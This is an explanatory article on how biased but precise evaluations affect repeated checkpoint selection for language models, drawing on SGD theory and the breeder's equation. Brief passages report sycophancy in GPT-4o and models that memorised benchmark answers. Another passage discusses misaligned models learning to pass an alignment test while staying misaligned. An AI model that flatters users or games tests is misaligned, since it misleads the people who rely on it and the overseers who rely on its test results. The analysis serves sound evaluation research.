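# Does a biased but low-noise evaluation accumulate error when it is used again and again to choose AI checkpoints?

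## What is a biased but low-noise evaluation, and how is it used to pick checkpoints?

Training a large language model produces many versions of it, because the training software saves copies at intervals and developers also train alternatives with different data or settings. A checkpoint is any saved version that a developer could keep, train further or launch. Developers can't measure a model's quality directly, so they choose among checkpoints using a score, which may be the share of test questions the model gets right, the marks another AI model gives its answers, or the ratings its users give it.

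An evaluation score is noisy if repeating the evaluation with new questions or raters would give a noticeably different number, and biased if every repeat would give roughly the same wrong number. Developers can reliably reduce noise, mostly by adding questions and raters, but their methods for detecting bias are much weaker, so many of the scores they use every day are precise but systematically wrong.

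### One round, and then the next

A round starts from the incumbent, the checkpoint currently in place. The developer makes one or more candidates to replace it, runs the same evaluation on all of them, and keeps whichever scores highest.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a round for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Staff tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them into a single candidate. They ran offline tests of its mathematics, coding, chat and personality, had in-house experts talk with it, and ran safety checks. Then a small number of users received the candidate in an A/B test, a trial that gives some users the new version and others the old one, and the company compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. On all this it decided whether to launch. (OpenAI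 published the account because one such decision, in April 2025, had gone wrong.)

Within a single training run, the procedure is more mechanical. *PragReST* (2026), a paper on getting models to grasp implied meaning, saves a checkpoint after every training step, scores each one on the same held-out questions, and picks the most accurate. The judge that scores those questions also supplied the reward during training, so its errors affect both the checkpoints produced and the choice among them. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, also keeps the checkpoint with the highest success rate on its validation tasks, but it reports results on a separate benchmark that played no part in the choice. The validation tasks are a selection set, meaning their scores determine which checkpoint is kept. An audit set consists of items or expert judgements that are never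 used to make any decision, which is why it can measure real progress.

The winner becomes the next incumbent, developers derive new candidates from it, and the cycle repeats. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model family of that name, describes a similar loop, though its rounds chose among mixes of training data rather than among checkpoints of one model. The team went through five candidate mixes for one stage of training, and the average score on its own benchmark suite rose from 49.7 in the first round to 50.7 in the third and 53.1 in the fifth. Because the same evaluation guided the choices, these scores alone don't show how much the models improved in other respects.

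### The score, taken apart

Let Q(c) stand for the true quality of candidate c, meaning whatever the developer wants the model to have. The score is then

S(c) = Q(c) + B(c) + ε(c)

where B(c) is the bias, the error that would remain after averaging over endless repeats of the evaluation, and ε(c) is the noise, which averages to zero over those repeats. The usual measure of how far a score strays from the truth is its mean squared error: square the error and average over repeats.

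E[(S − Q)²] = E[(B + ε)²] = B² + 2B·E[ε] + E[ε²] = B² + Var(ε)

The middle term drops out because the noise averages to zero. What is left is squared bias plus variance.

More data reduces the noise but not the bias. A model that answers 80 percent of independent questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.8 points on a 500-question test and 0.4 points on a 10,000-question test, while the squared bias, B², is the same on both. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) criticize public leaderboards that rely on AI judges because extra comparisons narrow the confidence interval around a number that is still wrong.

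A developer who only has to choose, however, does not need the scores to be right. The choice depends on differences:

S(a) − S(b) = [Q(a) − Q(b)] + [B(a) − B(b)] + [ε(a) − ε(b)]

Any part of the bias that is the same for every candidate cancels. That part is a constant offset. The part that favours some candidates over others is differential bias, and it does not cancel. Take three candidates and ignore noise:

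| Candidate | True quality | Score with 5 points added to all | Score with 5 points added to the wordiest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 77 | 72 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| C (the wordiest) | 69 | 74 | 74 |
| Winner | A | A | C |

Adding five points to every candidate's score does not change which one is chosen, but adding five points to C alone makes the developer choose a model three points worse than the best one available. Mean squared error is misleading here because, averaged over the three candidates, it is higher for the harmless offset (25) than for the bias that picks the wrong model (about 8). Differential bias is not always harmful. If C's true quality had been 66, its inflated score of 71 would still have lost to A, and if A had been the wordiest, the bias would have helped the right candidate.

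### Three signals that are precise and off

A large fixed benchmark is precise because it has many questions and every candidate answers the same ones. *Olmo 3* measured the noise in each of its benchmarks as the standard deviation over three runs, averaged over 14 models. The noise was 0.22 points on MMLU, an exam of many thousands of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, and 1.48 points on GPQA, a much smaller set of hard science questions. Every run used the same questions, so these figures leave out the noise that comes from which questions the benchmark's makers happened to include.

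The bias comes from faulty grading and from models having seen the tasks in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes both problems in a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks. Engineers audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. They found material flaws, most often tests that fail correct solutions, in 59.4 percent of those tasks, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A task that nobody can pass lowers every candidate's score equally, so it is close to a constant offset. Leaked answers can raise some candidates' scores more than others. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for certain tasks, and models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it. A developer comparing its own checkpoints therefore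 risks favoring one whose new training data happens to contain the answers.

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the answers of other models. It is cheap enough to mark thousands of answers, and its verdicts are consistent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the votes of repeated Qwen3 judges correlated at 0.94 or more on one test, so a jury of copies mostly repeats the errors of a single copy. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models grade one another on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions marked from 1 to 10. The average scores had little noise, with 95 percent intervals of at most ±0.27 points. Yet the small model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 8.02 when it graded itself, level with the best, and 5.99 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded it. Some of that gap comes from one judge being stricter overall, which would not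 change the ranking if it lowered every model's score equally. But the ranking did change, and three different models came top depending on the judge. In repeated draws, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51 percent of the time. The panel's average is itself only a proxy for true quality, and it would not reveal a bias that all five judges share.

Katoch and colleagues estimated the size of two such preferences from GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench. Coming from the judge's own model family raised an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.411, enough to turn an even match into a win rate of about 60 percent (they give no interval for that estimate). One standard deviation of extra length raised the log-odds by 0.163, which would turn an even match into a win rate of about 54 percent. Not all judges prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of the judges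 favoured padded answers, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

Even a judge with no favourites distorts the scale. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the expected share of answers judged correct as

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

where θ is the true share of correct answers, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and q₀ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the effect with a judge that wrongly accepts 30 percent of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10 percent of good ones. Under that judge a model with a true accuracy of 20 percent scores 42, and a model at 90 percent scores 84. Weak models gain, strong ones lose, and every gap shrinks to 60 percent of its real size, but the order survives. It survives only as long as the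 judge makes its mistakes at the same rates on every candidate. Fiedler compared two small models on mathematics questions where their true accuracies differed by 0.3 points. The raw verdicts of one judge put them 4.6 points apart, in the wrong direction.

User ratings from a large trial are precise because there are so many of them. With 100,000 ratings on each side, about half of them positive, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.2 percentage points. But users rate their impression of a reply, and OpenAI concedes that their feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) isolated a mild form of this by having moral advice rewritten to sound more receptive while the verdict stayed the same. Ratings rose by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale for comments written by people, and by 0.13 for comments written by models. This is bias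 if the developer cares only about the soundness of the advice, and a large trial would then measure the wrong thing precisely. If a considerate tone is part of true quality, the ratings are picking up a real difference.

### Why developers prize low noise

Suppose two candidates differ by one point in true quality, and the noise is independent and bell-shaped. On an unbiased benchmark with GPQA's 1.48 points of noise per score, the better candidate scores higher about 68 percent of the time. With MMLU's 0.22 points, it does so more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the quieter benchmark has a differential bias of half a point in favour of the worse candidate, the better one still scores higher about 94 percent of the time, far more often than on the noisier, unbiased benchmark. If the bias is a point and a half, the worse candidate scores higher 94 percent of the time, and rerunning the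 benchmark does not correct the mistake.

The classic argument for low noise predates language models. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied how to choose a classifier's settings by estimated error, and argued that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias. They wrote that unbiasedness in itself is "relatively unimportant" for selection, because the aim is for the setting with the lowest estimated error to be close to the one with the lowest true error. The lowest point of an unbiased, high-variance estimate moves from sample to sample, while a biased, low-variance estimate can have its lowest point near the right place every time. In their experiments, validation sets of 64 examples led to anything from severely under-fitted to severely over-fitted models, and sets of 256 kept the choices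 much closer to the optimum. These results are solid evidence that variance hurts selection, but the claim that a biased criterion can do better rests on a hypothetical drawing in which the bias happens to leave the lowest point almost where it should be.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) later compared biased and unbiased estimates directly in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable’s Maximum*. They tested three estimators of the best score that a given number of training attempts should produce, one unbiased and two that tend to come out too low. They ran 100 attempts for each of two text classifiers, one of them known to be better, then drew small samples of 15 to 30 attempts, 50,000 for each size, and counted how often each estimator picked the wrong classifier. The unbiased estimator did so most often. When the estimate is for as many attempts as the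 sample contains, its formula reduces to the single best score observed, which depends on one lucky attempt, while the biased estimators also give weight to the runners-up. But both biased estimators err downwards for both classifiers, and much of that error behaves like a constant offset, so the result is weaker support for using a score whose bias favours one candidate.

Low noise is also not enough by itself. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a benchmark's ranking of small models, trained on 25 different bodies of text, matched its ranking of larger ones. The ratio of the spread between models to the noise predicted the match, with a correlation of 0.79, but low noise alone did not. Because the comparison uses the same benchmark at both sizes, it would not reveal a bias present in both.

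When a developer makes this choice repeatedly rather than once, two intuitions conflict. One is that bias adds up while noise averages out. Random error may favour a wordy candidate one month and a terse one the next, but a bias toward length favours the wordy one every time. If each of 20 rounds lost half a point to bias, the total loss would be ten points. Twenty random errors of the same typical size, half of them helpful, would partly cancel and leave a net error of about two points. This assumes that each round's loss stays in the model and adds to the earlier losses.

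The other intuition is that a consistent error is harmless because it affects every candidate alike. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that every audio model used to judge spoken replies preferred longer ones. The ranking of the systems still stayed accurate, with a correlation above 0.9, partly because the preference favoured no particular system. This assumes that the candidates stay alike in whatever the evaluation gets wrong, even after many rounds of choosing the ones that score best on it.

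## Is picking the best checkpoint like taking a gradient step?

Researchers have debated both intuitions for decades in the mathematics of gradient methods, which improve a model without choosing among candidates. A gradient is the list of a function's slopes, one for each adjustable number in the model, and it points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. A gradient step changes every number at once by a small multiple of its slope, and training a neural network takes a very long series of these steps. Under fairly strong assumptions, keeping the best of four checkpoints moves the model, on average, in much the same way as a gradient step, even though the developer computes no slopes.

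### From a choice to a step

Describe each checkpoint by a list of numbers x. These could be the model's billions of weights, but a short list of traits, such as accuracy and typical answer length, works as well and is easier to picture. The incumbent sits at x₀ and each of K candidates at x₀ + u, where u is a random change from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. That matrix records how much the candidates vary in each trait and which traits vary together. Assume also that the score is locally linear, so that within the range of the candidates each unit of a trait adds a fixed number of points. If g is the list of those numbers (the score's gradient), a candidate's score differs from the incumbent's expected score by

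y = gᵀu + e

where gᵀu adds up each trait's change times its slope, and e is noise with variance s².

The variance of y is gᵀΣg + s², and its covariance with u is Σg. With normal variables, the average u behind a given y is y times the covariance divided by the variance:

E[u | y] = Σg · y / (gᵀΣg + s²)

The winner has the largest y. The largest of K standard normal draws averages k(K), which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The winning y therefore averages k(K) times √(gᵀΣg + s²), and substituting that gives the average move in one round:

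E[Δx] = k(K) · Σg / √(gᵀΣg + s²)

Selection multiplies g by Σ, whereas an ordinary gradient step only multiplies it by a constant. As a result, selection can't change a trait on which the candidates don't differ, and it also shifts any trait that varies together with one the score rewards. Suppose the training changes that raise accuracy also tend to lengthen answers, with a correlation of 0.5. Then selecting on a score with zero slope on length, and so no bias toward it, will still lengthen answers by half a standard deviation for every standard deviation of accuracy gained. If users dislike long answers, this is a harm the score doesn't measure.

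The formula describes only the average change, and any single winner also differs from the incumbent at random in directions that don't affect the score. If candidates vary independently in 10,000 traits, by one standard deviation in each, the winner of four typically lies about 100 standard deviations from the incumbent, but selection moves it only about one standard deviation. Over many rounds, the selected change grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the random change grows with the square root of that number, so the selected change slowly becomes larger relative to the random one.

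### What noise and bias do to the step

Noise appears in the formula only as s² in the denominator. It shortens the average step without turning it. Differential bias works through g, because the score's gradient is the sum of the gradient of true quality and the gradient of the bias, g = g_Q + g_B. Unless the two point the same way, the step turns. (A constant offset has no slope, so it drops out.) True quality changes on average by

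k(K) · g_QᵀΣg / √(gᵀΣg + s²)

and whether that is a gain or a loss depends only on the top line, which contains no noise.

Suppose candidate checkpoints vary independently by one unit in accuracy and one unit in length. True quality rises by one point for each unit of accuracy and falls by half a point for each unit of length. The developer keeps the highest-scoring of four candidates. The score counts accuracy correctly but may count length incorrectly.

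| Points the score gives per unit of length | Average change in true quality, no noise | Same, with 2 points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (unbiased) | +1.15 | +0.56 |
| +0.5 (mild bias) | +0.69 | +0.34 |
| +3 (strong bias) | −0.16 | −0.14 |

Removing noise makes the changes in each round larger, whether they are wanted or not. Selecting by the precise, mildly biased score gains more per round than selecting by the noisy, unbiased one, which is the usual argument for preferring low noise. But it also lengthens answers by 0.46 units per round, about twice as much as the same score with noise, while the unbiased score would have shortened them. Under the strong bias, removing noise makes the loss slightly worse.

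A precise score can speed up the drift toward longer answers once real improvements run out. When noise dominates the denominator, the step is roughly k(K)Σg/s, so it shrinks as the slopes shrink, as an ordinary gradient step does. Without noise, halving every slope leaves the step's length unchanged. If accuracy nears a ceiling, so that its slope falls from 1 to 0.1 while the mild bonus for length stays at 0.5, selecting on the noisy score lengthens answers by 0.25 units a round, hardly more than before. Selecting on the precise score lengthens them by 1.01 units, more than double the earlier rate, because length now accounts for almost all the differences in score between candidates. Whether such a drift continues or stops at an error floor (an error that remains however many steps follow) depends on how the slopes change.

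### Breeders and biologists got there first

Animal breeders have worked with a version of this formula since the 1930s. The breeder's equation, which Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations*, credits to the breeding scientist Lush, reads

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the herd's average, and R is the response, the amount by which their offspring exceed it. The heritability h² is the share of the trait's variance that comes from genes. A cow may give a lot of milk because of her genes or because of good pasture, and only the genes reach the calf. Pasture plays the part of noise. If genes contribute variance σ_A² and environment σ_E², keeping the best of K gives S = k(K)√(σ_A² + σ_E²), and multiplying by h² gives

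R = k(K) · σ_A² / √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

which is the selection step for a single trait with a slope of one. Breeders normally keep a fraction of a large herd and not the best of a handful, so their k comes from a different formula, the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the fraction kept, as in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*. For the top quarter of a large herd it is 1.27, somewhat more than the 1.03 for the best of four.

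Lande extended the equation to many traits in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average traits, G their genetic covariance matrix and W̄ the population's mean fitness. The Price equation of 1970 is more general. It splits any change in an average trait into two parts,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

where w is an individual's fitness. The covariance captures selection, since traits that go with having more offspring become more common. The other term captures any systematic difference between offspring and their parents. The equation is true by definition and needs no assumption about normal distributions or straight lines. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, recovers Lande's equation from it by assuming that offspring resemble their parents on average and that fitness is locally linear. The covariance between fitness and traits then becomes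 the covariance matrix times a slope, the same move that produced Σg above.

Reading this as optimisation is not new either. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, showed that selection moves a normally distributed population along a gradient rescaled by the population's own covariance, and built an optimiser on that basis. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, went further and wrote natural selection, Newton's method, stochastic gradient descent and the popular Adam optimiser all in one form:

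Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is a slope of performance, M is a matrix that rescales it, b is what Frank calls bias, and ξ is noise. Frank uses "bias" differently from people who work on evaluation. His b includes things like momentum, whereas the bias of a faulty score would be part of f, where it can't be distinguished from a real improvement. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent" and derives several standard optimisers from evolutionary assumptions, but complains that Frank's law is taxonomic, meaning that it labels the parts of an algorithm but doesn't determine which mechanism could produce it. That complaint applies here too, because writing checkpoint selection as a gradient step doesn't by itself establish the conditions that theorems about gradient methods require.

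Evidence from cattle supports the formula's predictions of direction. *How economic weights translate into genetic and phenotypic progress, and vice versa* (Simianer, Heise and colleagues, 2023) applied the many-trait version to German Holsteins, which breeders had selected on an index of six groups of traits. The predicted mix of genetic progress matched the observed mix well, and slightly better once the calculation allowed for errors that were correlated across traits. But the weights that would have reproduced the observed progress exactly differed substantially from the official ones, and one had the opposite sign. So a breeder can use an index to forecast roughly how a herd will change, but can't reliably infer the index's weights from the herd's progress. This is about the most favorable case for the formula, because a dairy population supplies far more candidates than a model developer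 ever has, and its traits depend on many genes.

### How hard one round pushes

The strength of a round also has a measure that does not depend on traits or units. Rank all possible candidates by score and let q be a candidate's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A candidate picked at random is equally likely to fall anywhere. For the best of K to land at q, one candidate must land there and the other K − 1 must land lower, which makes position q exactly K·q^(K−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

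KL = ln K − (K − 1)/K

The unit is the nat, and one nat means the winners are typically about 2.7 times as likely with selection as without it. Picking the best of two comes to 0.19 nats, the best of four to 0.64, and the best of a hundred to 3.62.

Researchers long treated this expression as exact for choosing the best of n answers from a language model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the shift can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit. The expression is nearly exact when every outcome is improbable, as it is for checkpoints, because two training runs almost never produce identical weights. Even then, ties and noise in the scores bring the real shift below the bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees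 For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound and versions for other measures of divergence.

Since K·q^(K−1) never exceeds K, one round of selection can make any kind of candidate at most K times as common. If one candidate in a hundred owes its score to leaked answers, the best of four will be such a candidate at most 4 percent of the time. Training on the score has no such limit. It produces changes that random variation would almost never produce, and a run applies thousands of them. However, selection's limit multiplies over rounds. After 20 rounds of best of four, each starting from the last winner, the limit is 4²⁰, about a trillion, and the total shift can reach 12.7 nats.

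A small K keeps selection mild. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares selection with a more flexible optimiser, a stand-in for training, in a toy problem small enough to compute exactly. Under one faulty score, true reward rose to 0.666 with the flexible optimiser, then dropped to 0.398 at a strong setting. With best-of-n selection, it peaked at 0.680, then fell toward 0.100 as n grew. Under another faulty score, both methods lowered true reward from the start. The toy problem leaves out how neural networks learn, so it gives little indication of how fast this would happen in a real model, but it does show that selection can lower true reward too.

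Some alignment researchers nevertheless think selecting by a test is fundamentally different from training on it. In their example, one in ten of a developer's training ideas produces an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. Half of the models that pass are aligned, so a developer who tries ideas at random until a model passes has raised the chance of alignment from 10 to 50 percent.

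Now suppose the developer penalises failing the test during training, and that a small change in weights could make any misaligned model that fails the test pass it while remaining misaligned. Training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10 percent.

The benefit of selection depends heavily on how many ideas work and how much more likely aligned models are to pass the test. If only 1 percent of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, selection raises the chance of alignment to about 2 percent. In the main example, the test multiplies the odds of alignment by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. Whether running it again helps depends on why misaligned models pass. If they passed by luck, a second run would multiply the odds by nine again and raise the chance of alignment to 90 percent. But a biased,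 low-noise test implies that they pass because of a stable trait, so the second run passes the same models and the chance stays at 50 percent.

Critics of the argument point out that a developer's ideas may mostly succeed or fail together because they come from the same people and assumptions. They also point out that training on a test can still be the better choice if it raises the share of aligned models by more than it weakens the test. If training raised that share to 60 percent but made the test worthless, it would still beat selection, which gives 50 percent. Real developers also use earlier scores to decide what to try next instead of drawing ideas at random, and the more they do that, the more selection resembles training.

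### Where the likeness fails

The comparison with a gradient step assumes a continuous distribution of candidates, but a developer chooses among a handful of checkpoints. The average step describes many repeats of a round that the developer runs only once, and a team choosing among five data mixes, as the Olmo 3 team did, cannot move to a point between them. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, proves when repeated steps of Lande's kind settle on a peak, but excludes discrete encodings and selection by rank, which includes keeping the best of K checkpoints. The shape of the distribution also matters. Houchmandzadeh gives the example of a herd that mixes two breeds, in which the visible trait looks bell-shaped although the genetic values have two peaks. The ratio of response to selection differential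 then changes with how strictly the breeder selects. A round that pools checkpoints from two training recipes could behave the same way.

The score is also curved, so its slope changes from step to step. On a simple curved peak with curvature a, Ridenhour's steps of size p change the distance from the top from x to (1 − pa)x. They overshoot but still settle if pa is between 1 and 2, and diverge if pa is greater than 2. The spread of the candidates acts as p, so a team that tries large changes near a peak risks overshooting it. A developer who rejects any candidate that scores below the current checkpoint can't lower the score this way, as plain gradient steps can, but can still pass the peak of true quality if the score's own peak lies further on. If the curvature is mild, the formula needs only a small correction. Frank's derivation shows that selection follows the slope of the best straight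 line through the candidates' scores, which becomes the gradient as the candidates get closer together. Very strong selection is harder to correct for because, as Otwinowski and LaMont found, it leaves so few effective variants that the normal approximation breaks down even on a perfectly quadratic landscape.

That rule of refusing anything worse than the incumbent changes the arithmetic more than it might seem to, because random changes usually do harm. Lengler and Ravi (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model*, study a model in which each proposal changes quality by a normal amount with mean −δ and standard deviation 1, and the algorithm keeps it only if it is better. The setting is meant to resemble the tuning of machine-learning systems. With one incumbent and no noise, the average gain per proposal is

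φ(δ) − δΦ⁺(δ)

where φ is the height of the normal curve at δ and Φ⁺ the area beyond it. That comes to 0.40 when proposals are neutral on average, 0.083 when δ is 1 and 0.0085 when δ is 2. Progress slows enormously, but it never reverses, because an exact score lets nothing harmful through.

Selection with a biased score can accept proposals that lower true quality. Suppose δ is still 2 and each proposal's score includes an independent bias with mean zero and standard deviation 1. About 8 percent of proposals now score higher than the incumbent. On average, their scores are 0.64 higher but their true quality is 0.68 lower, and the bias accounts for the difference. The selection-step formula assumes changes centred on zero, so it would have predicted a gain in quality from the same score. Noise of the same size would do equal damage in that round, but scoring the winner again would expose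 it.

Heavy-tailed effects, in which a few candidates differ enormously from the rest, make the formula fail in another way. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of one point among candidates, and each candidate has a 1 percent chance of having seen the test answers in training, which adds ten points to its score without improving its quality. The standard deviation of that bonus is also almost exactly one point, so the formula predicts that the gains from selection will be split evenly between true quality and the bonus at every K. But a candidate that has seen the answers wins whenever there is one in the round, which happens in 4 percent of rounds with four candidates, 18 percent with 20 and 63 percent with a hundred. The average gain in true quality is 0.99 points for the best of four, 1.54 for the best of 20 and 1.09 for the best of a hundred. On average, testing a hundred candidates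 gives the highest score of the three but a worse model than testing 20.

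## When does error build up in stochastic gradient methods with biased gradients?

Where selection does resemble a gradient step, seventy years of mathematics bear on whether a repeated bias adds up. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who sets a level x, such as the dose of a drug, and observes a noisy response. The experimenter doesn't know the average response M(x), only that it moves steadily in one direction as x rises, and wants the level at which it equals a target α. If the response rises with x, the method corrects the level after each response yₙ by a fraction of the miss:

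xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(α − yₙ)

The step sizes aₙ shrink over time, for example as 1/n. Their sum is infinite, so the method can reach the right level from any starting point, but the sum of their squares is finite, so the noise averages out. The level then converges to the right one. Methods that find an answer from noisy measurements in this way are called stochastic approximation.

If the instrument overstates every response by b, the method still settles, but at the level where M(x) + b = α. For example, if a gauge overstates each drop in blood pressure by 2 points, an experimenter aiming for a drop of 10 ends up with the dose that produces 8. Further experiments neither reduce this error nor add to it. The size of the error in the dose depends on the slope of the response. If each milligram lowers blood pressure by half a point, the dose is 4 milligrams off; if each lowers it by a twentieth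 of a point, the dose is 40 milligrams off. If the response hardly changes with the dose, the error can be very large.

### What one biased step does

Gradient descent is the case in which the response is the slope of a loss and the target is zero. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, analysed it for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method for training neural networks. Let f(x) be the loss, which for a developer could be the gap between a model's true quality and the best attainable. Each step is

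xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ(∇f(xₜ) + bₜ + nₜ)

where γ is the step size, ∇f the true gradient, bₜ the bias and nₜ noise that averages to zero. They assume that the bias satisfies

‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + z²

The constant m (between 0 and 1) covers proportional bias, which grows and shrinks with the true slope. The constant z covers additive bias, which remains even where the true slope is zero. To keep the formulas short, we assume the noise has variance s² everywhere, though Ajalloeian and Stich also allow noise that grows with the gradient.

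If the slope of f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the loss after a step can't exceed the straight-line prediction by more than a curvature penalty:

E f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − γ∇fᵀ(∇f + b) + (γ²L/2)(‖∇f + b‖² + s²)

For step sizes up to 1/L, the terms that multiply ∇f by b cancel, which leaves

E f(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ) ≤ −(γ/2)‖∇f‖² + (γ/2)‖b‖² + (γ²L/2)s²

Putting in the assumption about the bias gives their one-step lemma:

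E f(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ) ≤ −(γ/2)(1 − m)‖∇f‖² + (γ/2)z² + (γ²L/2)s²

Without noise, a step is sure to help as long as the true gradient is larger than the bias. Gradients tend to be large far from the optimum, so a modest bias hardly matters there. Near the optimum, the gradient shrinks while the additive bias stays the same size, so the bias eventually exceeds the gradient. The noise term scales with γ², where γ is the step size, while the other terms scale with γ. Halving the step size therefore halves both the progress and the harm from bias, but cuts the harm from noise to a quarter.

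### Why the error usually levels off

To get from one step to many, Ajalloeian and Stich use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition:

‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f*)

Here f* is the lowest possible loss. The condition requires the slope to be steep wherever the loss is far above its minimum, so something always pulls the method back, and μ measures the strength of that pull. A bowl satisfies it. Write Fₜ for the expected excess loss, E f(xₜ) − f*. Combining the condition with the lemma gives

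Fₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − γμ(1 − m))Fₜ + γz²/2 + γ²Ls²/2

Each step removes a fixed share of the existing error and adds a fixed amount of new error. The earlier total of ten points, from 20 rounds that each lost half a point, is correct only if no loss is repaired. If each round repaired a tenth of whatever loss had built up, the total would be 4.4 points after 20 rounds and would never exceed five.

Applying the inequality T times produces the main theorem:

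F_T ≤ (1 − γμ(1 − m))ᵀF₀ + z²/(2μ(1 − m)) + γLs²/(2μ(1 − m))

The term with F₀ is what remains of the starting error, which shrinks geometrically. The other two terms make up the error floor. Each is the new error added per step divided by the share of error that each step removes. In that division, the step size γ cancels from the bias term but one factor of γ remains in the noise term, so smaller steps reduce only the noise term. Once the starting error has gone, taking more steps reduces neither.

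The function f(x) = x²/2 gives a simple example. Its gradient at x is x, and its minimum is at 0. If the gradient estimate has a bias of 0.2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the step size is 0.1, the method settles around −0.2 instead of 0. From x = 1, the expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.0003 after 17 steps, because the average x passes through 0 on its way to −0.2. The expected loss then climbs to 0.019 by step 50 and levels off at 0.0203. Anyone measuring the true loss between steps 17 and 50 would see error building up, although it was approaching a fixed limit. From x = −1, the average x approaches −0.2 without passing through 0, so the expected loss only falls.

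Ajalloeian and Stich tested the predicted loss floor on a badly conditioned ten-dimensional least-squares problem, adding a constant bias of 0, 0.001 or 0.1 to the gradient. The 0.001 bias mattered only when there was no noise, while the 0.1 bias determined where the loss levelled off. These results agree with the theorem, but the problem was designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

For losses without the PL condition, they prove a weaker result that limits only the slope, and a small slope doesn't guarantee a small loss. The average squared slope along the path eventually falls to about z²/(1 − m), plus a noise term that shrinks with the step size. They also construct a biased gradient that makes the method stop where the squared slope is exactly z²/(1 − m), so no better general guarantee is possible.

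### A precise biased signal against a noisy unbiased one

On the same bowl, call the signal with a bias of 0.2 and noise of 0.1 signal A, and compare it with signal B, which has no bias and noise of 1. The update is

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)xₜ − γb − γnₜ

In the long run x averages −b. Its variance v must satisfy v = (1 − γ)²v + γ²s², which gives v = γs²/(2 − γ), so the long-run loss is

½(b² + γs²/(2 − γ))

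| | Signal A (bias 0.2, noise 0.1) | Signal B (no bias, noise 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of one reading | 0.05 | 1 |
| Long-run loss at step size 0.1 | 0.0203 | 0.0263 |
| Long-run loss at step size 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0025 |

A single reading of A has one-twentieth the mean squared error of a reading of B. But at a step size of 0.1, A's loss is only about a quarter lower than B's, and at 0.01, B's loss is an eighth of A's. A gives the lower loss at step sizes above about 0.078, and B does below that. If the step size shrinks to zero on a Robbins-Monro schedule, B's loss goes to zero while A's stays at 0.02.

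On this bowl, the general theorem's bias term is exact, but it overstates the effect of noise by a factor of almost two, so it would put the flip at about 0.040.

However, smaller steps make the method slower. It needs about 22 steps to remove nine-tenths of its starting distance from the resting point at a step size of 0.1, and about 230 at 0.01. A training run has thousands of steps, but a team choosing among checkpoints rarely has 230 rounds. With few rounds and large changes in each, the case for the precise signal is stronger than it looks from the long-run figures for small steps.

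Averaging several readings per step also reduces noise but not bias, as *Wall-Clock Complexity for Zeroth-Order Optimization with Tunable Oracle Fidelity* (2026) notes for gradient estimates. Averaging twenty readings of B per step would match the accuracy of one reading of A. At a step size of 0.1, it would also cut B's long-run loss to 0.0013, while averaging twenty readings of A would leave A's loss at 0.0200.

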